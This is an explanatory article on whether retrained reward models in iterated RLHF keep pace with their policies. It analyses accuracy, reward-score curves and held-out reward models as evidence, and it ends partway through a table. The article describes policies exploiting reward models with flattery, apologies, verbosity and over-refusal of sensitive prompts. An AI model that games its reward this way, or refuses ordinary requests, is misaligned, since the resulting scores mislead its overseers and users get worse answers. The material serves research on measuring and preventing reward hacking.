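# Metrics used to claim that retrained reward models caught up with the policy

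## What would it mean for a retrained reward model to catch up with its policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Few people could write a formula for a good answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) laid out the general plan, in which the reward model and the policy learn at the same time, with a user continuing to supply feedback.

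The reward model's score only approximates the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. With enough training, a policy tends to find exploits, which are kinds of answers that the reward model scores above better ones. The usual remedy is to repeatedly collect comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Some papers claim that the reward model then keeps pace. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes training data meant to let the reward model track the policy's shifts between iterations, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that updating the two models together mitigates the shift. Whether such claims hold depends on which of three things "keeping pace" means.

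### One round, step by step

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the loop as an algorithm. It starts with a policy already fine-tuned on example answers. The policy answers each prompt twice, and a labeller marks the better answer. This comparison is on-policy because both answers come from the current policy. The labeller is usually a person in a deployed system, but simulations use a gold reward model, a larger reward model whose scores researchers treat as the true reward so that they can measure the smaller one's errors.

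Next comes the reward model. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(x, y_0) - R(x, y_1)\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the answers, and $R$ is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the labellers made. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

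The policy then trains to raise the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference policy, typically the one that training started from. The fraction compares how likely the answer is under each policy. Averaged over the trained policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A KL budget replaces the penalty with a cap of $k$ nats. Once the policy is trained, the loop begins again with its answers.

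Teams may pool the comparisons from all rounds or keep only the latest, and they may restart the policy from the original checkpoint or continue from the last one. Wolf and colleagues tested these choices in simulation, where the gap between learned and gold reward narrowed over four rounds but did not close.

### Why the reward model falls behind

A reward model learns from one policy's answers and then has to score another's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the first policy's answers is generally not the best fit to a later policy's, even with unlimited labels on the old answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the related point about scores in general that, even with infinite data, the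 fitted reward depends on whose answers the labellers compared.

The standard measurement of the damage comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. When they trained policies against these smaller models, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. They called this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above).

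Gao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, and retraining affects them differently. One is noise. If the learned score equals the true reward plus independent error, selecting for high scores partly selects for positive errors; with normal distributions and equal variances, half of the apparent gain is error. The other is extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Because policy training searches for high scores, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. *CoRe* (2026), which deals with video generators, attributes the problem to a lack of supervision in regions that optimisation creates.

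Labeling the policy's new answers gives the reward model supervision on them. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as the direct option, but they call it costly and slow and reweight the old comparisons instead. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to predict the benefit of new labels. Splitting the same total distance into $n$ rounds would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log n$, while the $\alpha$ term, which accounts for the loss to noise, would not change. The prediction assumes that the constants stay fixed across rounds and that the distances add up. They did not test it themselves.

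A retrained reward model that fits one batch of comparisons may also not fit the next. It trains on answers from the last policy, and the next policy then trains against it and moves away again. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this kind of retraining for chat models in production. The reward model of 29 December 2024 agreed with labellers on 74.2% of the static-chat comparisons in the batch it had newly taken in. On batches that came after their own training data, reward models in the same project agreed with labellers roughly 55 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Prompts and labellers may differ between batches as well, so the drop is not a clean measure of policy drift.

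### Three meanings of "caught up"

(a) *The reward model ranks the current policy's answers correctly.* This concerns pairs of answers from one policy at one moment.

(b) *The score tracks the true reward over the course of this policy's training.* When the score rises between two checkpoints, the true reward rises by about as much.

(c) *No policy within a given budget can exploit the reward model much.* This covers policies that nobody has trained yet.

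A reward model can pass (a) but fail (b). If every answer now opens with a flattering phrase that the reward model overvalues, the extra score cancels out when two of those answers are compared, so the ranking may be perfect even though the average score is inflated. A reward model can also pass (b) but fail (c), because a longer training run, or one with a different random seed or training method, might find an exploit that the first run never sampled.

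Meaning (c) is the strictest about overstated scores, but satisfying it does not guarantee the other two. A reward model that offers little to exploit may still misorder responses of nearly equal quality or undervalue real improvements. Even so, (c) is the meaning that matters for a developer who plans to keep training against the reward model, because nobody has yet seen the next policy.

### Exploitability as a quantity

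The word comes from game theory. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate exploitability*, describe it as a player's performance against the worst-case opponent. For a reward model, the opponent is whichever policy opens the widest gap between apparent and real improvement. A working definition, and not a standard one, is:

$$E_k(R) = \max_{\pi:\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le k} \Big\{ \big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] - \big[J^{\star}(\pi) - J^{\star}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \Big\}$$

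$J_R(\pi)$ is the average score that the reward model gives to answers sampled from policy $\pi$ over the range of prompts. $J^{\star}(\pi)$ is the average true reward of the same answers. The first bracket is the improvement over the reference measured by the reward model, and the second is the true improvement. Their difference is the overstatement, and the maximum is taken over every policy within $k$ nats of the reference. The result is never negative, because the set includes the reference policy, which has an overstatement of zero. It also cannot shrink as $k$ grows. To compare one round's reward model with the next, $k$ and the reference have to stay the same.

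The two rewards also need a common scale. Subtracting the reference policy's average gives them a common zero point but not a common unit. A reward model whose scores were double the true reward would rank every pair correctly and give the policy nothing to exploit, yet the formula would still produce a gap. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by setting the initial policy's average to zero, normalising the spread of the gold scores and rescaling the learned scores against validation labels.

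How large should $k$ be? Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled answers costs about 6 nats, while the reinforcement-learning runs of Wolf and colleagues went past 200. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing training methods by KL, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and a large, aimless one hardly at all. (The maximum in the definition takes in the well-aimed changes.) Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the sensible budget to the amount of data. In their model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

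$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimisation no longer raises the ceiling, and a score that keeps climbing is increasingly overstatement. The logarithm grows slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of their experiments, adds only about 6 nats. The theory assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowledge of the rewards, and its authors leave adaptive collection to future work, so it does not settle what comparisons gathered round by round can support. It does make a bare "caught up", with no budget attached, hard to interpret.

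Nobody can check every policy in the set, but training one and measuring its overstatement gives a lower bound on the maximum, sampling error aside. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures overstatement directly, using an exact checker for the true reward while the policy trains against a degraded one. After 150 steps, the degraded checker's score was 0.940, and the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Subtracting the degraded checker's overstatement for the starting policy from the final difference of 0.273 gives a lower bound on exploitability. With another imperfect checker, the true reward rose to 0.875 and the checker's score ended below it. That run produced one policy that did not exploit the checker, which does not limit how much a different policy might exploit it.

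How far the lower bound falls below the maximum depends on the search. Timbers and colleagues were able to compare attackers' winnings with the exact maximum in a form of two-player Texas hold'em. Against a bot that always calls, their learned attacker won 1.61 big blinds (the game's basic stake) per game, while an older attacker built on poker rules of thumb won 2.31, out of a possible 2.33. Against a bot that plays at random, the learned attacker won 8.71 and the older one 5.69, out of a possible 8.80. So a small measured gap may come from a robust reward model or from a poor search, and we can't determine which from the size of the gap alone.

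A policy can improve even when the gap is positive. If the reward model's score rises by 1.5 units and the true reward rises by 1.0, the overstatement is 0.5, but the answers are still better than before. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reward under the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply, while reward under a panel of reference graders rose much less and then levelled off. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term reward hacking for cases in which optimisation pushes the true reward below that of the base policy. Exploitability registers the overstatement before any such fall.

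Zero exploitability is too strict a requirement. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a learned reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over all randomised policies, little beyond trivial cases such as a constant reward meets this condition. A more useful test is how large the overstatement can get at a stated budget, and whether retraining reduces it.

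### What the four usual metrics can address

Papers that claim a reward model has caught up mostly rely on four kinds of evidence. Accuracy on fresh comparisons is the share of newly labelled pairs from the current policy on which the reward model agrees with the labeller, and it addresses meaning (a) at best. A reward-score trend tracks $J_R$ over training, but meaning (b) also needs a measure of the true reward. A win rate from a model judge is the share of prompts on which a model such as GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to a named opponent's. It is at best a proxy for the true reward, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. In human evaluation, people judge the policy's answers, which can measure the true reward more directly, but only for the prompts and answers they see. None of the four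 involves a search for the worst policy within a budget, which meaning (c) requires, so a win rate can rise from round to round while exploitability stays the same.

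## What does accuracy on fresh comparisons from the current policy show?

Accuracy on fresh comparisons is the share of newly collected on-policy comparisons in which the reward model gives the labeller's choice the higher score. The comparisons have to be new to the reward model, or the accuracy partly measures how well the model fits its training data.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the definition for a prompt $x$ as

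$$\text{acc}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y, y'\}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(R(x,y) - R(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(R^{\star}(x,y) - R^{\star}(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

where $R^{\star}$ is the true reward and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the two signs match and zero otherwise. Averaging over prompts gives the reported number. Only the signs enter the formula, so a pair counts the same whether the reward model misjudges it by a hair or by ten points.

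The accuracy estimate also has sampling error. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.7 points, so a change of one or two points between rounds could be due to chance.

### Ties and clear-cut pairs

Two choices about which pairs to count can change the measured accuracy by more than a round of retraining might. The first is whether to include ties. In the formula above, a pair of equally good answers counts as correct only if the reward model gives both the same score, which almost never happens with learned scores. If 30% of pairs are ties and the reward model ranks 70% of the others correctly, its accuracy is 49% with ties included and 70% without them.

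Dropping ties is reasonable, since they have no right order, but it discards some useful evidence. For example, two answers may be equally good, but one opens with a flattering phrase that the reward model overvalues. The reward model scores that answer higher and the labeller calls a tie, so the pair is dropped, even though it shows the exploit about as clearly as a comparison can.

The other choice is how clear-cut the pairs are. When Meta built its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it asked annotators to grade how much better the chosen answer was, and it held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the pooled helpfulness test pairs. By grade, the figures were:

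| Annotator's grade for the chosen answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

A developer could therefore report anything from 55% to 81% for the same reward model, depending on which pairs they chose. One reason to report the clear-cut pairs is that annotators agree with each other more often on them, and Meta's developers thought they mattered most for improving the chat model. But the choice has to stay the same from round to round, and even then the mix of pairs can change. Meta found that the share of near-equal pairs rose sharply over its batches, because better models produced pairs that were harder to tell apart. If the four grades were equally common, the agreement rates above would average 66.0%. If the mix shifted to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from clearest to least clear,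 the same reward model would average 61.7%. (Both mixes are hypothetical.) Accuracy can therefore fall across rounds when the reward model hasn't changed, or stay flat when it has improved.

### The evidence that retraining keeps accuracy up

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case for the metric. In its method, the policy answers each prompt twice, the reward model labels the better answer, and the policy trains on those labels. At intervals, a gold source labels a small batch of the latest pairs, and the reward model retrains on them. Four of the paper's tasks have a formula for the true reward, so the correct labels are known. In one, called Word Collector, the policy writes 50 words and earns a point for each of 30 listed words it includes.

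They first trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, left it fixed, and tracked its accuracy on pairs from the changing policy, excluding ties. Accuracy fell on most tasks as training went on, most on Word Collector and an arithmetic task. At some points it was about 50%, which is no better than chance.

The retrained reward models did better on far less data. They started from 1,600 comparisons and received between 1,000 and 4,000 more during training, depending on the task. Their accuracy stayed above chance and in places improved. Singhal and colleagues plotted it beside the accuracy of the reward model each run had started with. This is the comparison to look for because harder pairs could explain a falling curve, but would not easily explain a gap between two reward models at the same stage of training.

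A more realistic test used a 7-billion-parameter chat model as the policy and an existing reward model, Eurus, to supply the gold labels. The retrained reward model beat the fixed one earlier in training, but by less than on the synthetic tasks.

Meta's evidence is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. Meta collected new comparisons every week because it expected accuracy to degrade quickly on answers unlike those in the training data. Over 14 batches and about 1.4 million comparisons, accuracy rose as the data accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. This shows that more data helped, but not how much of the gain came from using data from the latest policy, since each later reward model had both more data and newer data.

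The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, off-policy corrected reward modelling, aims for the same benefit without new labels. Each old comparison gets this weight in the reward model's training loss:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_0 \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the policy that produced the old answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one. Pairs that the current policy is likely to produce get more weight. With enough data, the weighted fit converges to the best available fit to the current policy's answers.

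The paper measures accuracy directly only in a toy problem, where a policy picks points on a plane and a very small neural network serves as the reward model. The first reward model ranked pairs well near the starting policy but lost accuracy as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then fell. After reweighting, the new reward model was more accurate around the current policy, and three such stages brought the policy close to the optimum.

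Their language-model experiments report win rates and gold scores, which are weaker evidence about accuracy than they may look. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons against reference summaries, as judged by the gold reward model, and three stages of the corrected method won 71.7%. But the method also resets the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. That change alone, with the original reward model, won 67.5%. About two thirds of the gain, measured on a single random seed, therefore came without improving the reward model. The weighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep the estimates stable, so a pair a billion times more likely under the new policy counted for at most about 2% more.

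Unlike fresh labels, reweighting is also limited to answers someone has already labelled, so it cannot add an exploit that is missing from the old comparisons.

### Exploits that accuracy barely registers

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers carries an artefact that the reward model overvalues, such as a confident closing line. If two answers are sampled independently, the probability that exactly one has the artefact is $p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$. In every other pair, the artefact's effect on the score cancels, as with the flattering phrase in the previous section.

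The table assumes a bad case in which the reward model misranks every pair that differs on the artefact, ranks 75% of the remaining pairs correctly, and gives answers with the artefact two undeserved points.

| Answers with the artefact | Pairs that differ on it | Measured accuracy | Inflation of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.20 points |
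| 60% | 48.0% | 39.0% | 1.20 points |
| 95% | 9.5% | 67.9% | 1.90 points |
| 99% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 1.98 points |

Accuracy falls as the share of answers with the exploit rises to 50%, then recovers as the share rises further. Accuracy is the same at 99% as at 1%, although the exploit inflates the average score 99 times as much. At either share, 1,000 test pairs would be too few to distinguish the accuracy from the 75% of a reward model without the flaw.

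A developer who measured often enough would catch the dip in the middle of the table, but measuring once per round may miss it, because policy training can take an exploit from rare to nearly universal within a round. The policy that maximises the penalised score from the previous section multiplies the odds that an answer has a feature worth $b$ extra points by $e^{b/\beta}$, if nothing else about the answer changes. With $b = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. An artefact in 1% of answers before training would appear in 99.6% of them afterwards, with a KL divergence from the earlier policy of only about 4.6 nats. The share of pairs that differ on the artefact would be 2% before the round and 0.9% after it.

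The formula also assumes that the artefact is equally likely on every prompt. If its frequency varies across prompts, the formula overstates the share of pairs that differ and makes the metric look better than it is. This is because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so only variation within a prompt can make them differ. If $p_x$ is the artefact's frequency on prompt $x$, the share of pairs that differ is $2p(1-p) - 2\operatorname{Var}(p_x)$. For example, suppose a policy trained against a reward model that overvalues refusals always refuses on half the prompts and never on the other half. Half of its answers are refusals, but no pair contrasts a refusal with an attempt.

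Pairing answers from different policies does much to fix this. In the example above, 98.6% of pairs would differ on the artefact if one answer came from the policy before the round and the other from the policy after it. Meta's comparisons partly had this property, since annotators chose between answers from two model variants, and the company sampled from both the new version and the previous one in the next round of annotation. Its stated reasons were to make the data more diverse and to check for regressions. Those pairs are not strictly on-policy, but they are better than on-policy pairs for finding an exploit that has spread throughout the policy's answers.

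### Labels that share the reward model's mistake

Everything so far assumes correct labels. Random labelling errors mostly make a good reward model look worse. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the labeller mislabels 20% of pairs, independently of the model's errors, the model's measured accuracy is 74%.

Errors that the labellers share with the reward model have the opposite effect and raise measured accuracy. In the earlier example, where 60% of answers had the artefact, the reward model's true accuracy was 39%. If the labellers also choose the answer with the artefact whenever only one has it, they agree with the reward model on all those pairs, and measured accuracy rises to 87%. If they do so only half the time, it is 63%, close to what Meta reported for a working system. Retraining on such labels would reinforce the mistake and raise measured accuracy on the next test.

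This failure is plausible because exploits often look like quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists verbosity and stylistic exaggeration among the typical results of reward hacking, and a hurried reader can mistake either for thoroughness. The review describes cases that people rated poorly, so human labels can catch them, but only if the labeller notices the problem in each pair.

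Simulations avoid the difficulty by defining what the true reward is. No answer can fool the labeller when that reward is a count of listed words. But when it comes from a gold reward model, or from GPT-4 scoring answers from 1 to 5 as in another of the D2PO experiments, accuracy means agreement with that model, even where the model is wrong.

### Accuracy and the gains from training

Meta's developers argued that, all else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy alone often does not support that inference.

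Their theory concerns the spread of scores. Policy training raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average. If a reward model ranks all the likely answers correctly but gives them nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy. Reward variance is the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles the lower bound. For a simplified kind of policy, they also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to train against, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises the true reward quickly if it gives a very high score to one good answer.

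The experiments used a large reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five smaller reward models. The five differed in the share of their training prompts that had on-policy pairs, which were sampled from the policy about to be trained. The other prompts had pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from other models. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's own scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. The experiments then put all the scores on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

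| Training prompts with on-policy pairs | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed ArmoRM scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, 0.83 with reward variance, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

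The negative correlation comes from only six data points, and one of them is a reward model built to separate accuracy from variance. Among the five ordinary reward models, on-policy accuracy and variance always rise together, so their effects cannot be distinguished with these data. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. The experiment does show that high accuracy is not sufficient for fast improvement, at least over short training runs.

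It also reports two results that favour measuring accuracy on the current policy's answers and measuring it again after each round. The reward model that never saw on-policy pairs had the best UltraFeedback accuracy of the five, at 76.2%, and the worst on-policy accuracy. Reward models with this combination worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking, so a developer choosing by the public benchmark would have picked the wrong one. In a second set of experiments, with publicly available reward models and several starting policies, the reward model that produced the largest true gain varied with the policy.

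Slow training and exploitability are different problems, though. A reward model that gives answers scores very close together may waste computing time, but if it ranks them perfectly, a policy that raises its score is at least moving towards better answers. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence, and they expect such models to be less prone to hacking. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner in long runs and could fall. Accuracy therefore matters most for the purpose here, keeping a policy from exploiting its reward model, but the measured accuracy covers only the answers the policy gives today.

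Retraining does not remove that difficulty, because the next policy moves away again. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats iterative RLHF as a game between the policy and the reward model. In that game, accuracy measured after retraining describes the position before the policy's next move. In one retraining experiment, accuracy stayed at about 78.5% while reward hacking returned.

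### What a high value rules out

With sound labels and randomly chosen pairs, high accuracy rules out the collapse that Singhal and colleagues saw in their fixed reward models. It also limits how common an exploit can be if the reward model misranks every pair that differs on it. If a share $p$ of answers contains the exploit, and that share is the same on every prompt, then $2p(1-p)$ of pairs differ on it, which can be at most one minus the accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the exploit must appear in fewer than 2.6% of answers or in more than 97.4%. At 66%, the best on-policy figure among the five ordinary reward models above, the excluded range shrinks to between 22% and 78%. Reading a few dozen answers should show whether an exploit appears in nearly all of them, provided the reader can recognise it as odd, but this still leaves rare exploits possible.

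Accuracy is almost exactly the right measure for one form of optimisation, in which a developer samples two answers from the policy and keeps the one with the higher score. Ignoring ties, on-policy accuracy is the probability that this method keeps the better answer. At 75% accuracy, it keeps the better answer three times as often as the worse one, though a few large mistakes could still outweigh many small gains. But choosing between two samples moves the output distribution at most about 0.2 nats of KL divergence from the policy, a tiny fraction of the distance covered in the reinforcement-learning runs of Wolf and colleagues.

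## What does a rising reward score show?

Accuracy can miss an exploit that has spread to nearly every answer, but the exploit still raises the average score. In the earlier example, the artefact that reached 99% of answers added 1.98 points to the average. On a chart of the policy's score over training, that increase would look like progress.

Papers usually plot the average reward score against training steps or KL divergence. The plot's meaning depends on which reward model produces the scores: the one the policy trains against, one that training never uses, or, in simulations, the gold reward model.

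### The reward model used in training

Policy training is designed to raise the reward score and nearly always does, even when the true reward has begun to fall, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

The early part of the curve looks much the same whether or not the reward model is any good, and an argument in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why. The paper reports that when Anthropic trained chat assistants, the score rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose training shifts the policy's answer probabilities by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The average score then changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so it changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The score gain therefore grows with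 the square root of the KL divergence, so increasing the divergence from 1 nat to 4 doubles the gain.

This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the starting policy is not already the best one under those scores. A reward model fitted to coin-flip labels should therefore produce a similar early curve.

A reward score can rise without the answers getting better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a policy could raise its average by apologising more. At an early stage of the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the balance between two kinds of prompt. The policy's scores had reached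 the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data on prompts that tried to provoke harmful answers, but were still well inside the range on ordinary requests for help. The policy had over-optimised for harmlessness while it still had room to improve on helpfulness, and a single average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden this.

That comparison is an easy and useful way to read a reward curve. Once the policy's scores approach or pass the top of the range in the reward model's own training data, the reward model has few examples to support them. This suggests that the scores may be wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are.

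The score is more trustworthy if the reward model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that people prefer an answer with a two-point lead 88% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward models were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons. They argued that a score gain therefore predicts how often people will prefer the new policy, as long as the scores stay within the range they had checked. But calibration was worse at the high scores that policy training pushes toward, and even with weekly retraining, the scores overstated how much people preferred the later policies.

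Adding up gains is also risky. If policy A leads B by two points and B leads C by two points, the formula implies that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues point out that the real preference may well be weaker, even when both two-point leads are calibrated, because human preferences need not fit a single scale.

### Scores from different rounds share no scale

Suppose a policy ends round one with an average score of 3.2. The developers then retrain the reward model, which gives the same policy 0.4, and further training raises the policy's score to 2.9. The policy gained 2.5 points within round two, but the 2.9 can't be compared with the earlier 3.2 because the two scores come from different reward models.

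The reason is that Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, and only between answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that each prompt can have its own constant. For any function $C$ of the prompt, the reward model

$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) + C(x)$$

fits the comparisons exactly as well as $R$ does, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt and the constant cancels. It also cancels in policy training. The policy that maximises the penalised score gives each answer a weight proportional to $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, and a constant multiplies the weights of all answers to a prompt by the same factor. Two reward models could therefore train identical policies and report averages ten points apart.

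The unit of the score can also change. If labellers choose the better of two answers 75% of the time, the fitted scores are $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ points apart. If more careful labellers in the next round choose it 90% of the time, the gap becomes $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so the same improvement counts for twice as many points. In a simulation where the gold model always labels the same answer in a pair as better, no finite gap fits best, because widening the gap always raises the probability the formula gives to the labels. The unit then depends partly on when reward-model training stops.

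Fixing the zero point is fairly easy, but the fix affects what the curve means. Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples, and they warn that unrelated plots in their paper may use different sets. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. They needed it to combine several reward models, and it works well for that. In iterated RLHF, if each reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, the penalty would make the current policy's answers average about zero at the start of every round, however good they had become.

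Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested in *Poolwise* how much the prompt constants matter in a different task, choosing training data from a pool of answers to many prompts. They kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores, then subtracted from every score the average that the same reward model gave to reference answers to that prompt, and selected again. The subtraction cannot change the ranking of answers to any one prompt, but across six open reward models it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers. The average human helpfulness rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

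So the prompt constants in these reward models were large, and they were not pure noise, because removing them made the selection worse. But a reward model can rank pairs well and still have poor constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their information about each prompt's average rating. The version with no such information ranked pairs slightly better than the version with the correct averages (76.1% against 75.3%), but it selected answers that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

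Even within a round, the reward curve can move because the prompts changed. Many training charts plot the average score of each batch, and each batch has different prompts. Scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts removes that problem.

Scoring policies from several rounds with a single reward model puts their scores on the same scale. Bai and colleagues did this with their final reward model, which was trained on all their data. The initial models' answers scored lowest, answers that an early reward model chose from several samples scored higher, and answers from the policies of the iterated rounds scored highest. However, the final reward model may have inherited errors from the earlier ones, and the later policies may have learned to exploit those errors.

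*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* describes how errors in the reward model could persist or grow. The policy's answers become the next round's training data, so they affect the reward model's parameters. The paper shows that the full gradient of the policy's objective has two terms: the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a term that accounts for the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model. A policy trained on both terms would discount answers that the reward model currently overrates. Standard iterated RLHF drops the second term, so the policy moves towards those answers, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. In the paper's experiments with small networks, this reinforcement was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. The score could then rise round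 after round, even on a common scale, while the answers got worse.

### A second reward model kept out of training

Machine-learning researchers normally detect overfitting by testing a model on data it has not seen. In 2022 Bai and colleagues applied the same idea to policy training. They split a fixed set of human comparisons in half and fitted a separate preference model, their name for a reward model, to each half. They trained the policy against one, the training preference model, and used the other, the test preference model, only to score the policy's answers during training.

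The two average scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training model's average was higher. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and each time the scores agreed early and then diverged. They concluded that reward models become less robust at higher scores and that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one.

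If the training model's score and the test model's score diverge only late in training, the gap suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training model. If the two models merely used different units, their curves would have separated from the start. The policy may still have been improving after the gap opened, because the test model's score can keep rising, though more slowly.

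The lack of a gap is much weaker evidence. Bai and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive because both preference models might fail in the same way. A simple model shows how much this could hide. Suppose that answers differ in true quality and that each reward model adds an error to it. All the quantities are normally distributed and independent, and the total error varies as much as true quality does. Part of the error is common to both reward models. If the policy moves towards answers that score four points higher under the training model, the averages change as follows:

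| Share of error variance common to both models | Gain under the training model | Gain under the held-out model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

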